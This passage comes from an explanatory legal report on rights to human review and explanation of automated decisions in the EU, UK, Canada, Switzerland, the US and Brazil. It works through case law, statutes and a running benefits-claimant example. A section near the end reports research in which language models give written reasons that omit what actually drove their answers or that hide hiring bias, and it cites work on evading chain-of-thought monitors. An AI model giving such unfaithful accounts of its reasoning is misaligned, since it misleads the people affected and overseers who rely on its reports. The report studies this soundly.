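2. She may ask the platform to review the decision. Her representatives may ask on her behalf, in line with national law or practice.
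3. The platform must send a precise and reasoned written reply within two weeks. If it receives her request on 5 March, the reply is due by 19 March.
4. If the block infringed her rights, the platform must correct it without delay and within two weeks at most. Where it cannot correct the decision, it must offer adequate compensation for the damage.
5. The platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

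Pellow waited five months for a result that this courier could get in a few weeks. The compensation rule is less clear than the deadlines. Unblocking the account lets the courier work again but does not return the earnings she lost in March. The platform could argue that it has corrected the decision and owes her nothing more. She could reply that it must pay for the lost weeks because it cannot correct them. Her reading fits the article's purpose better. The article also excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under an older Union regulation on online platforms.

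Wrongful blocks seem common enough for the procedure to matter. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own reports from outside the Union, so they give only a rough idea of the error rate in Europe.

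Most European couriers cannot use the procedure yet. Unlike the GDPR, a directive generally binds private companies only once a state has written it into national law. The deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026, and all but four of the 27 member states missed it (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted only three, leaving out Lithuania.

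Among the other states, Haász reported that Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had put parts of the directive into law, and that about ten had finished consultations or published work plans. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight that had not published a draft, including Denmark and Germany. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) records that the chamber representing the German states asked the federal government for a bill on 25 September. The Court of Justice can fine states that miss such deadlines, and in 2025 it ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Until Germany acts, a courier in Berlin has to rely on Article 22 and argue that the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

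### The Digital Omnibus and the future of Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Union's digital laws. The European Parliament summarises it in *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The package would have changed Article 22 from a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision into a list of the conditions under which such decisions are allowed. It would also have applied the article's contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision.

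The first change would probably have made little legal difference, because the CJEU already treats the article as a ban with exceptions. But people would have lost a sentence they can quote in a complaint, as they did with the drafts of the AI convention.

The second change concerns the word "necessary". A bank can always hire more people to read loan applications, so automation is never strictly necessary, and on that reading the contract exception would almost never apply. Supporters in business argued that the amendment only clarified that the exception has a practical use. They could add that the safeguards would stay, so a rejected borrower could still ask for human intervention.

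*The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital rights network EDRi, describes the proposal as weakening one of the GDPR's key safeguards. There is good reason to agree. At present a company has to explain why the contract requires an automated decision, and an obvious objection is that a human could make it. Having to meet that objection may be unreasonable for a bank with 20,000 applications a week, but it is sensible for an employer with thirty applicants. The amendment would have removed the requirement for both. It would not have affected Pellow, whose city needs a law rather than a contract to justify automated decisions.

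The member states, which negotiate through their ministers in the Council of the EU, appear to have dropped the idea. The Council's presidency circulated a first compromise, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February 2026. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the changes to the structure of Article 22 seemed to be gone from the draft.

The ministers agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) lists its main points on the GDPR, including the definition of personal data and the training of AI models, but does not mention Article 22. This suggests that the ministers did not bring the change back, though a short summary could have omitted it. The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*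 (Rudl, 2026). Only then can Parliament and the ministers negotiate a final text with the Commission, which could still press for its original proposal. The existing wording of Article 22 applies until a new text takes effect.

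## What do other countries' laws provide?

The United Kingdom, Canada, Switzerland and the United States have signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. If they ratify it, they will have to meet Articles 14 and 15, largely through their existing laws. Brazil has not signed the treaty. Its data protection law gives people a right to have automated decisions reviewed but doesn't require a human to do the review.

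| Where | What triggers the protection | Is the reviewer human? | Before or after the decision? | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes, on request | After | Some police and security work |
| Canada, federal departments | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision | A human takes the final decision at the two higher impact levels | Before | Lower-impact systems |
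| Switzerland | An exclusively automated decision with a legal or considerable adverse effect | Yes, on request | After | Consent, contracts on the terms requested, some federal decisions |
| United States, federal agencies | AI output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Yes, where appropriate | After | Waivers, national security systems |
| California | A business's system that replaces human decision-making | Yes | Before or after, as the business chooses | Smaller businesses, some hiring and admissions |
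| Colorado | Output that materially influences a consequential decision | Yes, on request | After | Reviews that are not commercially reasonable, fraud prevention, much of health care and insurance |
| Brazil | A solely automated decision that affects a person's interests | Not necessarily | After | Policing, public security and defence |

### The United Kingdom replaced the ban with safeguards

After leaving the European Union, the United Kingdom kept its own copy of GDPR Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with new Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards. The new articles apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

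Under these rules, a British city could let the program suspend Joan Pellow's housing benefit by itself, without the specific legal authority that a city in the European Union needs. The city would have to give her information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest it. But it could provide all of this after her payment had stopped, and the articles set no deadline.

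The ban still applies to decisions that use sensitive data. A body may automate these decisions only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or a law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest.

Under the British Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which helps Pellow, because the official relied only on her score. The British test is in the statute, whereas the European data protection authorities reached a similar result only through guidelines. The Act does not define "meaningful", but a minister may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. One such regulation could bring thousands of claimants under the safeguards or exclude them. The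 law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026.

The police can withhold the safeguards when necessary for reasons such as protecting an investigation or public security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect does not have to request this and may never know about it. The law's wording sets a higher standard for the police officer who reconsiders a case than for the city official who answers Pellow, since the ordinary safeguard mentions only "human intervention".

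The intelligence services have a much looser test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision is not entirely automated if an official has a "confirm" button, even if the official never opens the file.

Pellow would lose all four safeguards if the official had read her file. The AI treaty also requires that people get enough information to contest decisions that a system "substantially informed", so the United Kingdom would have to meet that duty through other law. Benefit claimants can appeal to a tribunal, but a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after glancing at a ranking usually has nowhere to appeal unless she can allege discrimination.

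### Canada requires a human for higher-impact decisions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is a policy that binds federal departments, but not provinces, cities or companies. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision. If a federal department paid Pellow's benefit, she would therefore not have to argue about what the official's click meant.

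In Canada, a government department must complete an impact assessment and publish the results before putting an automated decision system into production. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores factors such as the project's effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, how long those effects last and whether they can be reversed. The score determines which of four levels the project falls under. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV people must intervene at specified points and a human must make the final decision.

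It could be hard to assign a level to a program like the one in Pellow's case. A suspended payment is easy to reverse, which suggests a low level, but the loss of a flat is not easy to reverse. The department answers the questionnaire about its own project, so it has a reason to consider only the payment. Publishing the assessment gives outsiders a chance to object if they find it.

Canada's approach has a clear advantage over a right to request review, because the human decision comes first and people get it without asking. But an official can make that final decision without reading the file, as happened to Pellow. The directive also creates no new appeal. Departments must tell people about existing recourse, so someone who would have a poor right of appeal against a human decision is no better off when the decision is automated.

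A Canadian federal AI bill would have imposed duties on private companies for high-impact systems, but it died when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued in January 2025. In Quebec, a person subject to a solely automated decision must get a chance to give their views to an employee who is in a position to review it.

### Switzerland gives a review to people who are refused

Swiss law allows automated decisions, subject to Article 21 of the Federal Act on Data Protection, in force since September 2023. In the English version in Prighter's *Article 21*, the article applies to a decision "based exclusively on automated processing" that has a legal consequence or a considerable adverse effect. The company or federal body must inform the person about the decision. The person may then give their view of the result and ask for a natural person to review it, according to the Swiss data protection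 commissioner's *Duty to provide information*.

The contract exception applies only if the decision is directly connected with a contract and the person gets what she asked for. A bank whose program approves a loan on the requested terms has no duties to the borrower under Article 21, but if the program refuses the loan, she can ask for a human to review the decision. The other exception, explicit consent, is as doubtful here as under the GDPR when the person needs the money.

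Swiss federal bodies must label their automated decisions as such. According to the FDPIC, people who have a means of appeal also have a right to human review. Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) instead reports that this right does not apply where the authority need not hear the person before deciding. Swiss administrative law allows authorities to decide without hearing the person first when the decision is open to a formal objection, among other cases. The exception makes sense if a human then reads the objection, but Article 21 does not guarantee that.

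The act covers companies and federal bodies, so Pellow's city would fall under the data protection law of its canton. As in the United Kingdom, the article does not apply if an official takes a real part in the decision.

### The United States has no general federal right

No federal statute in the United States gives people a general right to have a human make or review an automated decision. The Constitution protects some people against decisions by public authorities. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. If that rule applied to Pellow's benefit, she could show someone her son's lease while the city was still paying. That is stronger protection than Article 22 of the GDPR guarantees her. A bank or private employer would not have to give her such a hearing.

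The main guidance on AI for US federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. One practice is to give affected people timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice, for instance if it would seriously impede critical operations.

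The memorandum replaced one from March 2024, which had also required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision that harmed them. The newer list of minimum practices omits this notice, and people who do not know AI was involved are unlikely to ask for a review. Because the memorandum is an instruction to agencies, a claimant would probably struggle to enforce it in court.

### California lets the business choose

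California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027. They come under the state's consumer privacy law, so they bind only businesses, and only those above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. They cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment and health care.

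*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's rules with Colorado's. In California, a system is covered only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Pellow's official would not meet the second condition.

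A covered business must tell people in advance that it plans to use the system. It must then either let them opt out and use an alternative process, or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The lender therefore chooses whether a borrower may get a human before the decision or after it. An appeal will usually be cheaper for the lender, since most people whose loans it approves will never ask for one.

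A business owes neither if it uses the system only to assess how well someone will perform, for a hiring or admission decision, and the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This leaves a gap for job applicants, because an applicant with a wrong score may be unable to tell whether the system works for other people.

### Colorado rewrote its law before applying it

Colorado enacted a broad AI law in May 2024 but never applied it. The start date moved from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a legal challenge was pending, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Legislators then replaced the law in less than two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 57 to 6 in the House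 and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) reaches further than the British, Swiss or Californian rules. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision on education, work, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, but a human may still have made the decision. A person who suffers an adverse outcome can ask for a "meaningful human review" by someone who:

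- has authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- considers the relevant evidence that is available
- has training for the task
- does not default to the system's output
- has enough information to understand the output, its limits and the main factors behind it.

The official who rejected Pellow's complaint would have failed this test. But Pellow might not get the review. The act excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". Her city could also deny that it is a "person doing business in Colorado", as the act requires, even though the act lists public benefits among the decisions it covers.

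Others depend on the phrase "to the extent commercially reasonable", which limits the right to review. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. A first draft from August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), lists factors for deciding whether a review is reasonable, such as the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review and the size of the business. The draft puts the burden of proof on the business. It presumes that a review is reasonable when someone suffers a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need.

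Two of the draft's examples show how much the reviews could differ. In one, a landlord refuses to renew a lease because the system counted rule violations that the tenant had been cleared of. The reviewer has to consider her evidence. In the other, a shop refuses a customer a credit card because her credit score is too low. The reviewer may check only that the system worked properly and then confirm the refusal. If the score is wrong, this review will not reveal the error, and the customer will have to use her separate right to correct the data.

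The August draft also requires an answer within 45 days and, where possible, that the adverse outcome be paused until the review is complete. No other law in the table has a general provision for such a pause. The attorney general's office issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the rule on human review was still too prescriptive. Crenshaw argued that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override, but this description omits three of the statute's five conditions, including the duty to consider evidence.

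Crenshaw has a better point about the revised draft, which presumes that an output materially influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker saw the output and decided in line with it. The presumption would apply even to a careful reviewer who independently agreed with an accurate system. But the business can rebut it by showing that the reviewer examined substantial information herself. It seems fair to make the business prove this, because only the business knows what she examined. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

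Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, a business generally gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, if correction is possible. A tenant whose landlord ignores her request for a review cannot sue under the act, but she can still bring any claim she has under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

### Brazil kept the review and dropped the human

Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018 originally gave people a right to have a natural person review solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions that define their credit and employment profiles. In December 2018, before the law took effect, President Michel Temer removed the words "natural person" by provisional measure. Congress restored a version of the requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it and Congress let the veto stand. Article 20 still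 grants a right to review, but a company may use a program to carry out the review, including the same program that made the decision.

In his veto message, Bolsonaro argued that mandatory human review would make many business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would disrupt credit scoring, affecting the supply and price of loans. Human review would be costly for a lender that refuses thousands of small loans a day. But the text Congress passed left the details to the data protection authority, which was to consider a company's nature and size or the volume of data it handled. The authority could therefore have exempted start-ups while keeping the requirement for large banks.

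A stronger argument for the veto is that some mistakes do not need a human reviewer. If the city corrected the register and ran the program again, Pellow's score would presumably fall below 80 within seconds, whereas a human took five months to restore her payment. Colorado's August draft treats re-running the process with corrected data as one form of reconsideration. But a second run does not help if the rule is wrong or the program has no field for what makes the case unusual. The program will produce the same result, and the company can truthfully say that it has reviewed the decision. Citron found that claimants often cannot tell a wrong fact from a wrong rule, so a right to a second run with corrected data is a poor substitute for review by a human who can recognise both.

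Brazil's Senate passed AI bill 2338/2023 in December 2024. For high-risk systems, the bill would give people the right to get an explanation, contest a decision and have a human review it, taking account of the context, the risk and the state of the technology. A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies began examining the bill in 2025.

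## What must a person be told in order to contest a decision?

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know what to dispute. Article 14(2) of the AI treaty calls for sufficient information but does not list it. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

Score = 300 + 2 × months in the current job + 0.01 × yearly income in euros − 80 × missed payments

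The pass mark is 600. An applicant who has spent 24 months in his job and earns €30,000 should get 300 + 48 + 300 = 648 points. But his credit file wrongly contains one missed payment, so the program subtracts 80 points, leaving him with 568, and the bank refuses him. His options depend on what the bank tells him.

| What the bank discloses | In this case | What he can challenge |
|---|---|---|
| That it used a system | "A program assessed your application" | The use of the system, or the lack of a human |
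| Which factors the system considers | Time in the job, income, missed payments | An unlawful or irrelevant factor |
| What it recorded about him | 24 months, €30,000, one missed payment | A wrong fact |
| How those values led to the result | The formula, the 568 and the pass mark | A weight, the pass mark or the arithmetic |

If someone who has always paid on time is wrongly recorded as having missed payments, the recorded values would show him the error immediately, and he could send bank statements to disprove it. A list of factors would not reveal the error, because he would see "missed payments" on it, assume that it had counted in his favour, and probably blame his income.

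He cannot tell from them whether the error mattered. Another applicant with the same false entry, six months in his job and an income of €20,000 gets 432 points. Without the error he would get 512, so the bank should correct his file too, but it would still refuse him. With the formula and the pass mark, the first applicant can show that he should have passed. He can also dispute the rule, because one missed payment removes as many points as €8,000 of income or 40 months in a job would add, which seems harsh if the payment was a €15 phone bill.

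Joan Pellow's letter named only a factor, "household composition".

### Loomis and the secret weights

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided that a defendant did not have to be told how a computer program weighted the factors in his risk scores. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge referred to the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Neither Loomis nor the judge knew the weights, because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated them as a trade secret.

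Loomis argued that he could not contest the accuracy of a score without knowing how the program calculated it. The Wisconsin justices answered that he could check the questions and answers in the report against his own record. They also noted the sentencing judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. But they ruled that courts may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also required reports containing the scores to include a warning to judges that the method is secret, that studies have questioned its treatment of minority defendants, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

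A person who checks the answers can find a missed payment that was recorded in error, but not whether the program gives a factor unreasonable weight. Loomis also objected to the program's use of his sex, and he could not measure how much it had added to his score. The warnings do not make up for this, because a judge who learns that a score may be unreliable still does not know whether this defendant's score is too high or too low.

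Even a factual error can be hard to get corrected if the person doesn't know how much each input counts toward the score. In *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), the law scholar Rebecca Wexler described Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who found an error in the answers behind his COMPAS score. Because he did not know how the answers were weighted, he could not explain how the error affected his score or persuade anyone to correct it. The parole board eventually released him despite the score.

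### What Dun & Bradstreet Austria requires

European law gives people more, as a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month established. An Austrian phone company refused the contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency argued that the logic was a trade secret, but lost in court in October 2019. By then it had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit. It told her nothing more after the ruling, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done enough.

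CK sued again, and the case reached the CJEU. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must still provide an explanation even when the calculation is complex.

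The bank's formula has only three variables, so the applicant could use it to contest the decision, but a formula with four hundred variables would not help most people do so.

The Vienna court's expert had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also asked for the scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the agency had told the truth. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and pointed out that people have a separate right to see the data recorded about them and check that they are correct. CK could also demand the profile that the phone company had actually received, and an explanation of why it differed from the flattering score. She would still have to trust that explanation unless an authority or a court examined the system.

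The CJEU ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. National law may not, as Austria's did, exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the sentencing judge relied on a score whose weights no judge had examined.

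The right to an explanation applies only to the solely automated decisions covered by Article 22. Since the SCHUFA ruling, these include scores that a lender draws on strongly. Pellow may therefore have no right to an explanation if the official's click counted as meaningful human involvement. She has a right to see her recorded data either way, and a copy would have shown that her son was recorded as living at her address. But the city has a month to answer a request for data, and she had only thirty days to complain, so she would have had to complain first and send her evidence later.

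### German courts on the weights of a credit score

German courts disagreed about how much this right gives borrowers. In April 2025, the regional court LG Bayreuth (2025) ordered a credit agency to disclose which data had affected a score and with what weight. Two months later, the higher court OLG Nürnberg (2025) held that the borrower must prove that an automated decision took place, because the agency can see no more of the lender's process than the borrower can. In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, the law professor Ruth Janal (2026) complained that most German civil courts had carried on as if the CJEU had never ruled.

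On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four cases involving SCHUFA. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that if a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed these ratings against each other. It cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals, and a court in Dresden must now examine each score again.

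The ruling also makes it easier to prove that a score was decisive. If a refusal closely follows the transmission of a score, courts presume that the score caused it, as Hubrig (2026) explains in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*. Hubrig objects that people get the deeper explanation only after suffering a concrete disadvantage, such as losing a flat. This delay matters less for wrong facts, because the applicant with the false missed payment can ask for his recorded data before he applies for anything. But he cannot find out beforehand that one missed payment lowers his score by 80 points.

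A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. According to the consumer federation vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), it gives scoring a comprehensive statutory basis for the first time and specifies what agencies must disclose.

### Counterfactual explanations

A company can also explain a decision without revealing its formula. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed telling people what would have changed the result. The rejected applicant needed 32 more points, so the bank could tell him that he would have got the loan if he had earned €33,200. The CJEU said the Vienna court could find this kind of explanation sufficient.

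To find such a statement, a program searches for altered data x′ that stay close to the person's real data x but produce the desired score y′. It minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the score for the altered data, d measures the distance from the real data, and λ sets how strictly the result must match y′. Euros and months are not comparable, so Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide each change by the factor's typical variation, its median absolute deviation. Suppose half of all applicants are within €8,000 of the median income and within 20 months of the median time in a job. An extra €3,200 then counts as 0.4 and an extra 16 months as 0.8, so the program reports the income.

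The applicant now knows how to pass next time, but he still doesn't know about the false entry. The method also makes the explanation unlikely to mention such an entry. If most applicants have no missed payments, the typical variation is zero, so removing one counts as an infinitely large change unless the bank uses another measure. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended giving people several counterfactuals. The counterfactual "if you had no missed payments" would have alerted him to the error, but the bank chooses which ones he sees.

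The advice can also be wrong in practice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan warned in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that changing one factor may change another. If the applicant takes a new job at €33,200, his months in the job fall to zero and his score drops to 552.

A counterfactual can be true without revealing an unlawful rule. Suppose the bank secretly subtracts 40 points from anyone born abroad. A woman born abroad with 24 months in her job, an income of €27,000 and no missed payments would get 578 points instead of 618. The bank can truthfully tell her that an income of €29,200 would have been enough. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell acknowledged that although a counterfactual that changes a protected characteristic is evidence that the characteristic mattered, one that leaves it unchanged does not prove that it was irrelevant.

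A dishonest company could also design a model whose explanations hide unequal treatment. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained models on loan and crime data that seemed to require equally large changes from different groups to get a better result. When the input data was altered slightly, some groups could get that result with changes up to twenty times smaller. An auditor who looked only at the explanations for the unaltered data would have missed this.

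Counterfactuals are therefore useful to someone who wants to apply again, but they are a poor substitute for the recorded values when someone wants to contest the refusal.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deploying body based the decision on the system's output, but the output need not be the sole basis, so the official's click would not exclude Pellow. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, including public benefits, credit, recruitment and migration.

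The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where Union law does not already provide it. The bank's formula may fall outside the act if a manager chose the weights by hand, because the act, like the AI treaty, does not cover simple rules written entirely by people.

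Article 86 does not mention recorded values or weights. A city could tell Pellow only that a fraud program flagged her claim and that an official then suspended payment because of her household's composition. She could argue that "the main elements of the decision" must include the register entry, since the suspension was based on it, and her reading seems better. But the article would still entitle her only to an explanation, not to a review or a correction.

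The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The Digital Omnibus amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the amendments kept the general date and postponed only certain obligations and categories of system. Article 86 is in the chapter on enforcement, not the one on high-risk systems, so it appears to have applied since August.

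A company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules for such systems apply. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 December 2027 as the latest date the Commission proposed for applying the rules to Annex III systems. The legislators then replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The company's argument would leave Article 86 without effect until the rules apply, which is a reason to reject it, but the courts have not yet settled the point.

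The first references to the CJEU may not clarify Article 86 much. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists 17 questions from the Sofia District Court, where a phone company is suing a customer over unpaid bills. They include whether Article 86 lets a court demand the source code behind an invoice. Phone bills are not among the high-risk uses, so the article may well not apply. In December 2025, the CJEU rejected a second reference between the same parties as manifestly inadmissible because the Sofia court had supplied too little information, according to the Official Journal.

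The other case concerns two insurers and an expert who used software to write a report for the court. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* notes that the Sofia court also asked whether it may seek an interpretation of rules that do not apply yet. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) judged in May that neither case could succeed on Article 86 at that stage.

### Reasons written by a language model

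The CJEU requires an explanation of an automated decision to be concise and intelligible, and to describe the procedure "actually applied". An employer that must explain a rejection can ask the language model that screened the application to write the reasons. The text will probably be concise and intelligible, but it may give a plausible reason that played no part in the model's output.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total along one path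 and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had several models screen job applications that differed in signs of race and sex. When the researchers added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias, so a rejected man who received it would have found nothing in it to support a discrimination claim.

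Other results are more encouraging. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's written reasoning is more informative when the task is too hard for the model to solve without it, though judging a CV is probably not such a task. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give particular weights to the features of flats and loans, and the models could then report those weights fairly accurately. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the percentages may not hold for the systems employers use now.

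People also give false reasons for their decisions, sometimes without realising it. The law addresses this partly by holding an authority to the reasons it gives. If a rejection letter cites a missing diploma and the applicant has it, she can rebut the letter whether or not the diploma affected the model's output. So machine-written reasons can still help her challenge a factual error, if the employer is held to them.

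They help much less with a hidden rule. To find one, someone has to rerun the application with a different name, sex or university and compare the results. This has to be done several times because a model's answers vary. The applicant usually cannot do this herself, because she doesn't have the employer's instructions to the model or the exact version of the model the employer used. A regulator or a court could order the employer to do it, if the employer has kept the instructions and that version.

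## What must a reviewer know, be allowed to do and actually do?

The official who rejected Joan Pellow's complaint had her son's new lease and could have restored her housing benefit. No single European statute sets out what he should have done instead. The conditions for a real review come from data protection guidelines, the AI Act, a judgment about airline passengers and two disputes over taxi apps.

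### Authority, competence and all the relevant data

The European data protection authorities explained GDPR Article 22 in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018). Under these guidelines, human involvement counts only if it comes from someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision", who should consider all the relevant data. An official may formally have that authority but still find it hard to use. If he can confirm the suspension of a payment with one click but needs his manager's signature to let the payment continue, he will probably confirm too many suspensions.

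A competent reviewer knows both the benefit rules and what the score means. The guidelines give the example of a doctor's surgery whose computer puts a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. That profile may still be accurate if the patient never gets the disease, because it gives only a probability. Similarly, 84 out of 100 may be a sound estimate for claimants whose form disagrees with the register, even if Pellow is honest. A reviewer who checks only whether the program calculated the score correctly could find no error and leave her without rent money.

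After a decision, the reviewer must also consider what the person has added. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, from an EU-funded project on technology law and ethics, calls for a thorough assessment that includes this new information. The complaints official failed to do this when he gave the lease no weight.

In Britain, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* warns organisations not to confuse human review after a decision with human involvement in the original decision. So a company cannot use its complaints desk as proof that a human took part in the original decision.

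Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains that deploying bodies must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and ensure their AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, so Pellow's city does not have to meet them yet.

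Training and the authority to reject a score do not ensure that a reviewer examines the case. An official can attend a course on automation bias, have a "reject" button next to "confirm", and still confirm forty claims in a morning. Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows the official to disregard the score but does not require them to open the file.

### Five false matches in six

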